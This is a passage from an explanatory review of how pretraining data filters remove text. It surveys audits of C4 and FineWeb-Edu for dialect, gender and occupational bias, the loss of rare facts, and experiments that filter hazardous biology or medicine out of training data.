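Losses could create a loop if a model trained on filtered text helps train the next filter. Suppose a filter removes most informal writing about science, and a model trained on the remaining text comes to associate good science writing with a formal style. A developer then uses that model to label examples for the next filter, which learns to remove informal science writing too.

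The losses don't simply multiply from one generation to the next, as they do between stages, because each new filter can start from the full crawl. Only the teacher's bias carries over. If bₜ is the number of points by which the teacher in generation t underrates informal pages, a simple model is

bₜ₊₁ = a + c·bₜ,

where a is the bias from other sources, such as the prompt, and c is the fraction that filtering passes on. If c is below 1, the bias settles at a/(1 − c). With a = 0.2 points, that is 0.4 points for c = 0.5 and 2 points for c = 0.9. If c is 1 or more, the bias keeps growing until it reaches the end of the scoring scale.

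None of the pipelines described here comes with a measurement of c, so the loop is still a hypothesis. The value of c could be close to zero, since later training and the prompt shape much of a teacher's behaviour, and a stronger teacher may recognise good content in an unfamiliar style. To measure c, a developer could train two otherwise identical teachers, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and have both score the same pages. If the teacher trained on filtered text gave informal pages lower scores, the developer could train a filter on each teacher's scores and compare how many informal pages each filter kept.

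## What audits have found missing from filtered corpora

If a filter removed most informal writing about science, the finished corpus would show no sign of it. Readers can search a corpus for insults, errors or leaked test questions, but they can't tell from a gap whether a filter discarded the pages, the crawler never reached them or nobody wrote them.

Google researchers made the C4 corpus from the April 2019 release of Common Crawl. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) estimated that for every 100 C4 pages hosted in the United States, 3.4 are hosted in India and 0.03 in Nigeria. It is unclear from these figures how much of the gap is due to filtering, especially as many Indian and Nigerian writers may use servers abroad.

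A filtered corpus shows only q in the formula q(x) = p(x)k(x)/K, the mix of pages that survived the filter. To find k, the chance that the filter keeps a page, an auditor needs either the rejected pages or the filter itself. Developers rarely publish rejected pages and often delete them, but an auditor with a working copy of the filter can run it on any crawl to produce new ones. Researchers have used four main audit designs.

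| Design | What the auditor needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a corpus with and without one filter | Both versions of the corpus | Covers one filter in one pipeline |
| Run filters on text of known origin | Copies of the filters | The text may not resemble a crawl |
| Link pages to their authors' self-descriptions | Copies of the filters and a crawl | Omits sites that don't describe their authors |
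| Have people judge rejected text again | A sample of rejects | Readers disagree and can judge only a little text |

### What a word list removed from C4

C4's developers discarded every document containing any word from a public list of obscene terms compiled to keep them out of search suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made using all the other filters but not this one.

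The word list removed 7.6 percent of the documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21 percent of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, while the rest averaged 427. This is probably partly because longer documents have more chances to contain a listed word. If each word has an independent chance ε of being on the list, a document of N words passes with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. When ε is one in 10,000, a 400-word page passes 96 percent of the time and a 10,000-word page only 37 percent, so a medical handbook is much more likely to be removed than a short advertisement.

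Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the documents removed by the blocklist into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, containing 31 percent of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Some of the remaining 69 percent may still have been removed correctly, because a group's label describes its typical document, and the list also targets hateful language, which can occur in writing about politics.

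The team then estimated each document's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data on the places they came from. The word list removed 42 percent of the documents labelled African American English and 32 percent of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those labelled White-aligned English.

These figures depend on dialect labels assigned by a model. Deas, Vente and colleagues later checked the labels in *Data Caricatures* (2025), where three native speakers of African American English who had studied linguistics read 1,054 texts from C4. They found features of the dialect in 44.7 percent of the texts that the model had given a 50 to 60 percent probability of being African American English, but in only 23.0 percent of those it had given a probability above 90 percent. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms and musicians' names.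 The 42 percent removal rate therefore applies to a mixed set of documents, and the rate for genuine African American English could be higher or lower.

Deas and colleagues also used a different classifier to look for 17 grammatical features of the dialect, such as the missing "is" in "he at home". All were less frequent in C4 than in the version without the word list, which supports the direction of the earlier result.

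Even so, C4 contains so little of the dialect mainly because of the crawl and the other filters. Documents with the label make up only 0.11 percent of the corpus even without the word list, and 0.07 percent with it.

### Which writers the quality filters favour

A quality classifier can favour some groups of writers even without a list of forbidden words. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 quality filter from OpenAI's description, training it to tell Wikipedia, books and pages linked on Reddit from ordinary Common Crawl pages. They then ran it on 910,000 articles from student newspapers at 1,410 American high schools and matched the schools to census data.

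The classifier's score is the probability that a text is "high quality". In a sample of 10,000 opinion articles, with other features held equal, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised the score by 9 points, and using "I" or "you" lowered it by 5.

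Average scores were also higher for schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Each effect was small, with a one-point rise associated with either a doubling of home values or a 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. But together, the published coefficients imply a gap of about 11 points between a school in a wholly urban county where 60 percent of local adults have degrees and one in a wholly rural county where 20 percent do and homes cost a quarter as much.

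Together, these factors explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools. The comparison also doesn't control for the articles' subjects, and students in different places may have chosen different ones. The schools weren't a random sample, since all of them used the same website template.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the filter was simply detecting better writing by comparing its scores with other measures of quality. It scored articles from reliable and unreliable news sites about the same. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the essay question predicted the filter's scores far better than the marks did. These results make it hard to argue that the differences between schools reflect quality, though they don't prove that the differences were errors.

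Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, studied a much wider range of writers. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the creators' occupations and locations from those pages, and took one other page from each site. They tested six quality filters and four filters that identify English. For each filter, they calculated the share of each occupation's pages that would be kept if only the highest-scoring 10 percent of all pages were kept, and the share that would be removed if only the lowest-scoring 10 percent were removed. If occupation made no difference to the scores, both shares would be about 10 percent for every occupation.

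| Positive examples for the classifier | Occupation or role it kept most often | Occupation or role it removed most often |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked on Reddit | Correspondents (38%) | Home inspectors (33%) |
| Pages linked on Reddit | Game developers (43%) | Home inspectors (31%) |
| Pages cited in Wikipedia | Correspondents (32%) | Quilters (25%) |
| Wikipedia | Laureates (35%) | Wedding planners (21%) |

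A high removal rate for home inspectors' sites isn't proof of bias, because those sites may be mostly advertising. But the classifiers' preferences match their positive examples closely enough that the classifiers seem to select partly by subject.

Some results were unexpected. Nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations, even within the same topic, although organisations can usually afford more editing. A country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores. More prestigious occupations scored higher, but the effect was small.

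The English filters also worked unevenly across regions. One, CLD2, removed pages associated with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages associated with Northern Europe. Nearly 30 percent of the East Asian sites belonged to a single low-scoring group about industrial products, but Asian sites still had the lowest English scores after the team controlled for topic and length. Some pages did mix languages, but on others the classifiers mistook names of products, people or places for foreign text. The study probably understates the problem, because it includes only pages that another classifier had already judged more likely than not to be in English.

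Lucy and colleagues labelled about 91 percent of websites with the right country. A larger limitation than the labelling errors is that they tested each filter separately and mostly used a 10 percent cut-off instead of developers' actual thresholds. Their results therefore show which pages a filter scores low, but not how many a real pipeline would remove.

### Sixteen filters and one dialect

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality. They used equal numbers of African American and White-aligned web texts, as labelled by the dialect model with a probability of at least 80 percent. Thirteen filters gave the African American texts lower average scores. Two of the three exceptions were trained on Wikipedia, which is surprising because its style is so formal.

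The result is less certain than the count makes it look. In the check on C4, high-probability labels were the least reliable, so many of the "African American" texts may again have been lists of names and search terms. The White-aligned texts were also about 50 percent longer on average, and both Gururangan and Lucy found that learned filters tend to score longer texts higher. Finally, the team compared average scores, which don't show how many texts each filter would remove at its usual threshold.

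A second test used texts of more certain origin: tweets, hip-hop lyrics and transcripts of conversations. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured the transcripts, but transcripts are scarce online, so these filters may have few to keep. The test had no matching White-aligned texts, so it compared kinds of African American English only with one another.

Of the corpora the team examined, FineWeb-Edu had the smallest share of documents labelled African American English, at 0.0009 percent. The share was about 0.03 percent in a sample of FineWeb, the corpus from which FineWeb-Edu was filtered. By the mixture formula, the educational classifier kept these documents at roughly one-thirtieth of its average rate. Some of the removals were probably correct, since some of the labelled documents are lists of search terms, which an educational classifier should reject. The dialect labels are too noisy to show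 how much genuine writing was also removed.

### Which people the rejected text mentions

A filter can also remove text *about* a group, whoever wrote it. Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 kinds of identity term and measured how strongly each was associated with removal by C4's word list. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, is

log [ P(removed | term appears) / P(removed) ],

which is zero if documents with the term are removed at the average rate. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", had the highest values, above those for race and ethnicity.

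Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, examined mentions of named people instead. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 crawl and linked the names to Wikidata, a public database that records people's gender and place of birth. They then applied seven filters. The table combines their figures for Western and post-colonial people. Before filtering, women accounted for 21.5 percent of the mentions.

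| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| Profanity classifier | 0.2% | 0.8% | 21.4% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia examples | 15.4% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit-linked examples | 44.3% | 33.2% | 24.7% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters meant to reduce harm worsen women's underrepresentation. The removal rates support this, but these filters lower women's share of mentions only very slightly, and quality filters raise it by more. A pipeline that uses both kinds of filter could therefore leave women with a higher share of mentions than in the unfiltered crawl.

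These figures may understate the harm filters' effect, because the study counted only the flagged sentences, whereas C4's developers discarded the whole document. The sample also leaves out anyone too obscure to have a Wikidata entry. Some of the difference comes from what the harm filters target. Among Western women, the occupation they removed most often was pornographic actor.

A newer audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), reports the largest differences between groups. It covers four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content. C4's word list flagged 76.8 percent of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. It also flagged 61.4 percent of sentences mentioning women and 47.3 percent of those mentioning men.

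The team calculated these shares only on the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, not on all sentences about each group, and this can create a difference where none exists. Suppose the word list flags 20 of 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the other filters flag 20 more about the first group and 5 more about the second. Among the flagged sentences, the word list's rate is 50 percent for the first group (20 of 40) and 80 percent for the second (20 of 25), although it flagged 2 percent of all sentences about each group.

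The paper describes the excess flagging as common to all the systems, but its figures for pretraining filters are mixed. Hatebase, a list of slurs, and the toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus both flagged sentences about transgender people less often than those about cisgender people. HateBERT flagged almost nothing in either group. Of the four pretraining filters, only the word list that Dodge and colleagues had criticised five years earlier supports the finding for transgender people. All three guardrails flagged transgender mentions more often, which would matter for pretraining if a developer used a guardrail to filter a corpus or to label examples for a smaller classifier.

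The word list flagged 99.3 percent of the sentences mentioning Central America, and Llama-Guard, a guardrail from Meta, flagged 95.9 percent. A few sites with many near-identical advertisements could produce such extreme rates. The confidence intervals for these rates treat each sentence as independent, so they wouldn't reflect that repetition.

### What human readers would have kept

To check whether the flags were justified, Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of those the guardrails flagged. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was its practical information, and the second most common was its political viewpoint.

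The first figure is close to the 89 percent of wrongful removals that Llama's labels implied for the biology blocklist, but it can't be used as an error rate for a corpus. The team oversampled sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, which should contain more mistakes than a random sample. The students also judged isolated sentences, while many filters act on whole documents.

The annotators agreed on 85 percent of the sentences. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of their decisions are hard to reconcile. They marked 41 sentences for removal for presenting sex workers as commodities, but they marked 22, including an advertisement for call girls, for keeping because removal would make sex workers less visible. Other readers might well have decided differently.

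Dodge and colleagues had earlier inspected a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. These rates of wrongful removal are much lower than the students found, but the two audits used different text, questions and samples, so the difference doesn't mean that filters have become worse.

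There is less evidence of this kind for quality filters. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a paper on training models with a small German corpus, mentions a manual inspection of FineWeb-Edu documents. Most of the low-scoring documents had real faults, but a "non-negligible amount" (the paper gives no percentage) had useful information and only lacked a teaching style. In response, the developers trained a separate classifier for information value. Their strictest selection still required a high educational score, so it would have excluded the same kind of document.

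People can also check for unwanted text that the filters kept. The three guardrails flagged between 1.5 and 4.2 percent of the 257,210 sentences that passed all four filters, often for privacy, intellectual property or political content. Many of these flags may be false alarms, because the students rarely agreed with the guardrails.

In the study by Stranisci and Hardmeier, quality filters were no substitute for safety filters. The quality classifier with Reddit-linked examples kept 55 percent of all sentences but 69.3 percent of those that the harm filters had flagged, so the flagged sentences' share of the text rose by about a quarter. The classifier with Wikipedia examples kept 85 percent of all sentences and 90.5 percent of the flagged ones according to the paper's table, or 93.5 percent according to its text. On either figure, the share of flagged sentences rose slightly.

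### Which of these filters are still in use

The audits from 2021 and 2022 describe filters built for models that are now several generations old. DCLM's classifier uses the same method as GPT-3's original classifier, but with very different positive examples, so the earlier findings about news and politics may not apply to it.

Simple rules have changed less. Lucy and colleagues tested a set of quality rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, including the stop-word rule that DCLM's pipeline also uses. The Gopher rules removed 47 percent of pages from women's fashion sites and 19 percent of those from legal sites, partly because shops often show products in pictures and write little prose. Olmo 3's developers still use a fastText classifier to identify English, as did the developers of several models that Lucy and colleagues list.

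Word lists also remain in use, though some developers, such as Gowtham and colleagues, now delete only the lines that contain a listed word. Dolma's toxicity classifier, however, isn't among the seven groups of filters in Olmo 3's web pipeline.

*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes an educational filter modelled on FineWeb-Edu's classifier. The developers kept the top 50 percent of text in one late phase of training and the top 35 percent in the next. They also selected text by topic to preserve coverage of subjects such as science and technical documentation.

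### Which losses recur

Word lists and most learned filters disproportionately exclude African American English, but probably for different reasons. A word list removes a document for a single listed word, even if the writer used it casually or affectionately, while a learned filter gives a low score to text that differs from the positive examples it was trained on. Replacing the word list would fix only the first problem.

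Much of the evidence for the loss of text about sexuality and gender comes from one word list, which four of the six audits examined, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. A developer who stopped using that list might recover much of this text, unless a newer safety classifier wrongly removed it too.

The subjects that classifiers favour have changed the most. The GPT-3-style classifier favoured politics and sport, while FineWeb-Edu's favours science and health. Game developers had the highest retention rate of any occupation under the classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages, yet FineWeb-Edu's classifier removes nearly all text on games. Developers can change which subjects they lose by changing the positive examples or the prompt. An audit of one classifier is therefore weak evidence of which subjects are missing from another's output.

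English filters can carry such preferences into other languages. Sabolčec and colleagues conclude that adapting an English classifier doesn't in itself add regional or cultural bias if the original classifier and the embedding model are unbiased, but the audits give good reason to doubt that both are.

### When a lower retention rate is an error

A group's retention rate combines the quality of its documents with the filter's accuracy. If π is the share of the group's documents that belong in the corpus, a the share of those that the filter keeps, and b the share of the others that it keeps, then

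retention rate = πa + (1 − π)b.

A difference between groups in a or b is a systematic error, while a difference in π is not. Most of the audits measure only the total.

C4's word list kept 58 percent of the documents labelled African American English and 93.8 percent of those labelled White-aligned. If the list had kept 98 percent of the documents that belonged in the corpus (a) and 5 percent of those that didn't (b) in both groups, the proportion that belonged (π) would have to be 57 percent in the first group and 95 percent in the second. Such a large difference in π is possible because the first group contains so many mislabelled lists of search terms. The value of a probably differs too, since the word list contains words whose offensiveness depends on who uses them. To settle the matter, readers would have to judge removed and kept documents from both groups by the same standard, and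 the six audits contain very little evidence of that kind.

Relaxing a filter can also harm the groups it affects. Deas and colleagues found that C4's word list had removed many texts that annotators considered stereotyped or inappropriate for a language model to produce. The annotators still judged 24.5 percent of the remaining African American English stereotyped and 28.9 percent inappropriate. They agreed on stereotypes no more often than chance, so the exact figures mean little. But restoring everything the list removed would bring back offensive caricatures along with ordinary writing.

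None of the six audits trained language models on corpora with and without the missing text, so they can't show whether a loss made a model worse. Losing a little rare text might do more damage than losing a lot of repetitive text. The audits can still show where to look for harm, and even a rough retention rate is useful for that.

### Keeping and disclosing the rejects

For closed corpora, outsiders can't measure even the retention rates, because they have neither the filters nor the rejected text.

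Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now disclose less about filtering. Developers of some earlier corpora released both their filters and their data. Later reports often gave filtering only a sentence or two, and those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 didn't describe any filtering of harmful content. In *Invisible Source Skew*, Klonick and DiResta (2026) similarly complain that users have "no ingredient label" for the sources behind chatbots' answers. Their examples mostly concern web search and data purchases, but the complaint also applies to filtering.

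Different disclosures would allow different audits.

| What the developer discloses | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|
| Counts removed at each stage, by language, topic and website | Find stages with large or uneven losses |
| The filter and its threshold, or a service that returns its decisions | Test it on text of known origin |
| A random sample of rejects with their scores | Have readers estimate wrongful removals |
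| All rejects, or a list of their locations in a public archive | Rebuild the corpus without one filter |

Dodge and colleagues recommend documenting what a corpus excludes as well as what it contains, and they hosted three versions of C4 with different amounts of filtering. Stranisci and colleagues propose that developers publish each word list with its flag rates for different identity groups. Both proposals can work with estimates. A random sample of a few hundred rejected documents from each group would be enough to estimate how many of that group's removals were wrongful, if the people reading the sample could agree on what counts as wrongful.

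A developer may want to keep the rejected documents so that it can score them again with a better classifier, or restore a subject after discovering that a model is weak in it. Crawling the websites again may not work, because some will have disappeared. The Solar Open developers applied their filters while loading data for training, which let them change thresholds between phases without making several filtered copies of the corpus.

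The storage requirements are substantial but manageable. The 1.1 billion documents of unfiltered English text behind C4 take up 2.3 terabytes. At that rate, the 252.6 billion documents at the start of the Olmo 3 pipeline would need about 530 terabytes. A log could record each document's place in the archive, its scores and the rules it failed in 100 bytes, or about 25 terabytes in total. For pages from Common Crawl, an auditor could use the log to recover the text for as long as the archive remains available. For a private crawl, the developer would have to keep the text as well.

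Some rejected pages shouldn't be public. The pages that a good weapons filter rejects form a collection of weapons information, and open access to the filter would let people reword a dangerous page until it passed. Developers could instead give vetted auditors supervised access and publish only the counts. They may have to delete illegal material and private data, keeping only a record of the amount. As Lucy and colleagues point out, some authors don't want their work in a training corpus at all. A developer that keeps rejected pages for audits would need to separate them from pages it might later train on.

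## What the trained model fails to learn, and what it learns anyway

The audits show which pages filters remove, but a model can lose a page without losing the facts on it, because other pages may state them too. Suppose n documents state a fact and each survives the pipeline with chance s. If the survivals are independent, the chance that every one of the documents disappears is

(1 − s)ⁿ.

The table uses two values of s, 2.1 percent and 0.5 percent. The first is the share of tokens that DCLM's full pipeline kept from the sample Mohri and colleagues used. The second would apply to a subject whose pages survived at about a quarter of that rate.

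| Documents stating the fact | All disappear, s = 2.1% | All disappear, s = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | 95% |
| 50 | 35% | 78% |
| 200 | 1.4% | 37% |
| 1,000 | almost never | 0.7% |

These figures are rough. The 2.1 percent includes deduplication, which deletes all but one copy of a text, so the risk is lower when many of the n documents are copies.

A fact is more likely to lose all its documents when the filter's decisions are correlated. Suppose the 50 documents are pages on five websites, ten per site, and the filter keeps or removes each site as a whole. The chance of losing them all is 0.979⁵, or 90 percent, compared with 35 percent if the decisions are independent. Real filters fall between the two cases, since Ostendorff found that about half of the variation in quality scores was between sites. On average, about one of the 50 pages survives in both cases, but with correlated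 decisions most facts lose every page and a few keep ten.

Unequal survival rates also raise the total loss, even if the average rate stays the same. If half of such facts have an s of 0.5 percent and the other half 3.7 percent, the average is still 2.1 percent. But the filter wipes out 78 percent of the first half and 15 percent of the second, or 47 percent overall.

### How often a model must read a fact

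A model may not learn a fact if only one page containing it survives filtering. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes an experiment that mixed made-up facts into the pretraining text of 360-million-parameter models. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about those facts rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The Olmo 3 team repeated the best pages seven times, which would give a fact on one surviving page only seven exposures.

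*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2022) studied real facts by counting the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the paper found evidence that the link was causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents. The counts may exaggerate how often a model needs to see a fact to learn it, because a document can mention both a composer and a city without saying that the composer was born there.

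The number of exposures needed to learn a fact varies between models. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) treats factual recall as a joint function of model size and topic frequency, so a large model may learn a fact from too few pages for a small model to learn it. *LMEnt* (2025), which traces facts through pretraining, suggests that learning may also depend on when a fact first occurs in training and on how the text refers to the people and things involved.

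Varied wording also helps models learn facts. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reviews experiments with synthetic facts in which models could answer questions about a fact only if the training data stated it in several phrasings, and it reports a similar result. It also cites evidence that each exposure has a small effect, which fades unless the fact comes up again. A filter that selects for one style could therefore do more damage than one would expect from the number of pages it keeps. If the only pages left on a subject are encyclopaedia entries with near-identical sentences, the model is trained on the same facts repeatedly but in few phrasings.

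### Removing a subject on purpose

The clearest evidence that filters determine what a model learns comes from experiments that deliberately remove a subject from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, changing only how they applied their biology filter. They used the blocklist alone throughout training for one filtered model, and added the ModernBERT check in the final stage for the other.

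A model can score 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, the standard multiple-choice test, by always choosing the longest answer, and O'Brien and colleagues had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50 percent. They therefore made two harder versions of the test. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other uses cloze questions, for which the model never receives the list of options. The team computes the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjusts for length, and takes the most probable answer as the model's choice.

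On the cloze questions, the filtered models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of a chosen subject, lowered the multiple-choice scores further.

Further training showed the difference between missing and suppressed knowledge. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Even after training on 305 million tokens of papers about the target subjects, the filtered models still scored below the original unfiltered model. If the facts had already been in the filtered models, training on that much relevant text should have recovered them quickly.

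A near-chance score is also informative because a model can score above chance without knowing the subject. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested an English-trained model that had never read Persian on Persian questions with five options. It scored 26.0 percent on the hard version and 31.4 percent on the easy one, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. Similarly, when O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, the models' scores on the hazard questions often rose, perhaps because familiarity with biological language helped them pick plausible answers.

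Models trained on filtered data could still use the missing facts when the prompt supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of papers about the target subjects. They report that the filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model with the relevant abstract in the prompt. This weakens the filter as a safeguard, since a user with a search tool can supply the missing text. A search tool can also fill gaps that filtering creates by accident, as long as the model or its user realises that a search is needed.

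### Would a benchmark reveal an accidental gap?

The same models give some evidence of what happens when a filter removes harmless documents. By the earlier estimate, about 30 million of the 34.5 million documents that the blocklist removed from pretraining were harmless, yet scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension hardly changed. The model trained on blocklist-filtered data throughout did slightly worse on MMLU. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

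That conclusion is reasonable for general ability, but these tests could easily miss the loss of a narrow subject. A test of 14,000 questions, about the size of MMLU, might include only 20 on one small subject. If a model loses all knowledge of that subject, its accuracy on those 20 might fall from 60 percent to 25. Those seven additional wrong answers would lower its overall score by 0.05 percentage points, far less than the standard error of about 0.4 points that comes from the choice of questions alone.

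The general scores also left out the subjects most at risk from the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues reported MMLU in two parts, one with 53 subjects outside biology and one with high-school and college biology. They excluded virology and medical genetics from both because those subjects overlap with the hazard questions. The exclusion makes sense for separating wanted from unwanted knowledge, but a list containing "microcephaly" and "vertebrate cells" would be most likely to remove harmless pages in those two fields. The other three benchmarks test common sense and reading, which a model can learn from almost any text.

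The team acknowledges that its filters may have effects that standard benchmarks don't detect. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare knowledge, makes the same complaint about evaluation in general. A developer could test for such effects directly by sampling harmless documents from those the filter removed, writing questions about their contents, and comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues did this for the knowledge they wanted to remove, and the method would also work for knowledge they wanted to keep.

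### A few mistakes can undo much of a filter

Rathi and Radford studied how a filter's errors affect the trained model. They removed medicine from FineWeb-Edu while trying to keep related subjects such as biology, and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One filter discarded whole documents, and another replaced only the medical tokens, each with a placeholder.

The slowdown from filtering is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30. Token removal gave one of more than 7,000, which means the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute.

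Medical text is spread across too many documents for a document filter to separate it cleanly. Only about 23 percent of documents contained no medical tokens, and the document classifier flagged 18 percent, so roughly 59 percent passed the filter with at least some medical content. Only about half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical, so the filter also removed a lot of other text.

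A model can learn a surprising amount from brief passages. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which could produce basic French even though its training documents were in English, with only an occasional French phrase or sentence.

The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss on subjects far from medicine. The token-filtered models did slightly worse in biology. Their answers to health questions asked in ordinary language didn't acknowledge any lack of knowledge. One token-filtered model's answer attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. That model was trained with a variant of token filtering that leaves the medical words readable but doesn't train the model to predict them. Badhe and colleagues describe the same tendency to produce fluent falsehoods about rare subjects in general. A user who came across an accidental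 gap in a model's knowledge might therefore get a confident wrong answer and have no reason to suspect the gap.

Rathi and Radford then flipped some of the token filter's labels at random, so that it kept some medical tokens and removed some non-medical ones, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data. A small increase in errors made a fairly accurate filter much less effective, but further errors made less difference once the filter was already inaccurate. Even before any flips, the classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens, so the experiment can't show how well a nearly perfect filter would work.

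These flips were random, but a real classifier makes systematic mistakes, so it could leave one branch of medicine almost intact while removing nearly everything else.

Filtering that began 40 percent of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. A developer who discovers a leak halfway through a training run therefore can't fully correct it by filtering the remaining text.

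### Why the two kinds of error have different costs

A learning curve like the one for made-up facts would explain why the first few errors matter so much. The next table shows how many documents remain after a given share is removed.

| Fact | Documents before filtering | Share removed | Documents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 10,000 | 99.9% | 10 |
| Unwanted | 10,000 | 99% | 100 |
| Unwanted | 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 |
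| Wanted and common | 100,000 | 90% | 10,000 |
| Wanted and rare | 500 | 90% | 50 |

If 10,000 documents state an unwanted fact, a filter that removes 99.9 percent of them leaves ten exposures, while one that removes 90 percent leaves 1,000. In that experiment, 1,000 exposures were enough for the small models to learn a fact about as well as they ever did. A safety filter that catches nine in ten dangerous documents may therefore do almost nothing to stop a model from learning a fact that many pages state.

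Wrongful removals follow the same curve in the other direction. The common fact is barely affected by losing 90 percent of its documents, because it still has ten times as many as the small models needed. If the rare fact loses the same share, a model that would have learned it fairly well probably won't. The damage therefore depends less on how many harmless documents a filter removes than on how many other documents state the same facts. This may be why 30 million wrongful removals had so little effect on general benchmark scores, which mostly test widely documented knowledge.

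The exact numbers would differ for a larger model because it needs fewer exposures to learn a fact. Wrongly admitting a document would then be more dangerous and wrongly removing one less harmful, though no model can learn a fact that is missing from its training documents unless it can infer it from something else.

Lowering the threshold and adding compute can partly make up for a poor classifier, because even a poor classifier removes a larger share of the medical tokens than of the others. Rathi and Radford found that a lower threshold made models of any given size worse at everything. But as they added compute, the models came closer to combining poor medical prediction with good prediction elsewhere. They suggest this happens because large models can learn the wanted subjects from the text that remains.

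This remedy may work less well for rare subjects than the average indicates, because Rathi and Radford measured the recovery on broad collections of non-medical text, where common material dominates. More compute lets a model learn more from each remaining page, but it can't teach the model a subject if an aggressive filter removed every page about it. The largest model in the experiment had only 521 million parameters, and Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that get through any filter.

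A better classifier reduces both kinds of error. When Rathi and Radford set several classifiers to remove the same 20 percent of tokens, the more accurate ones made the trained model worse at predicting medical text for a given loss on other text.

### Can a model recognise what it has hardly read?

Developers sometimes want a model to know about unwanted text so that the model can identify or avoid it. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently filtered text. Filtering out toxic text made models produce less of it, but also made them worse at identifying it. Further training on specific tasks reduced these effects but did not eliminate them.

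In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They started with about 20 billion tokens from C4, the corpus whose word list removed so much harmless writing, and mixed in posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They trained a series of one-billion-parameter models, varying the share of 4chan posts from 0 to 25 percent. The models got steadily better at detecting toxicity as that share rose.

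The team then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity. Another was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for text the models wrote in response to one set of prompts.

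| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | C4 with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Before any treatment to reduce toxicity, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it. After every treatment it was less toxic, though only slightly after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more examples of toxic text forms a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which later training can target. Tests of the models' internal activity support this. The benefit of steering peaked at around 10 percent 4chan text.

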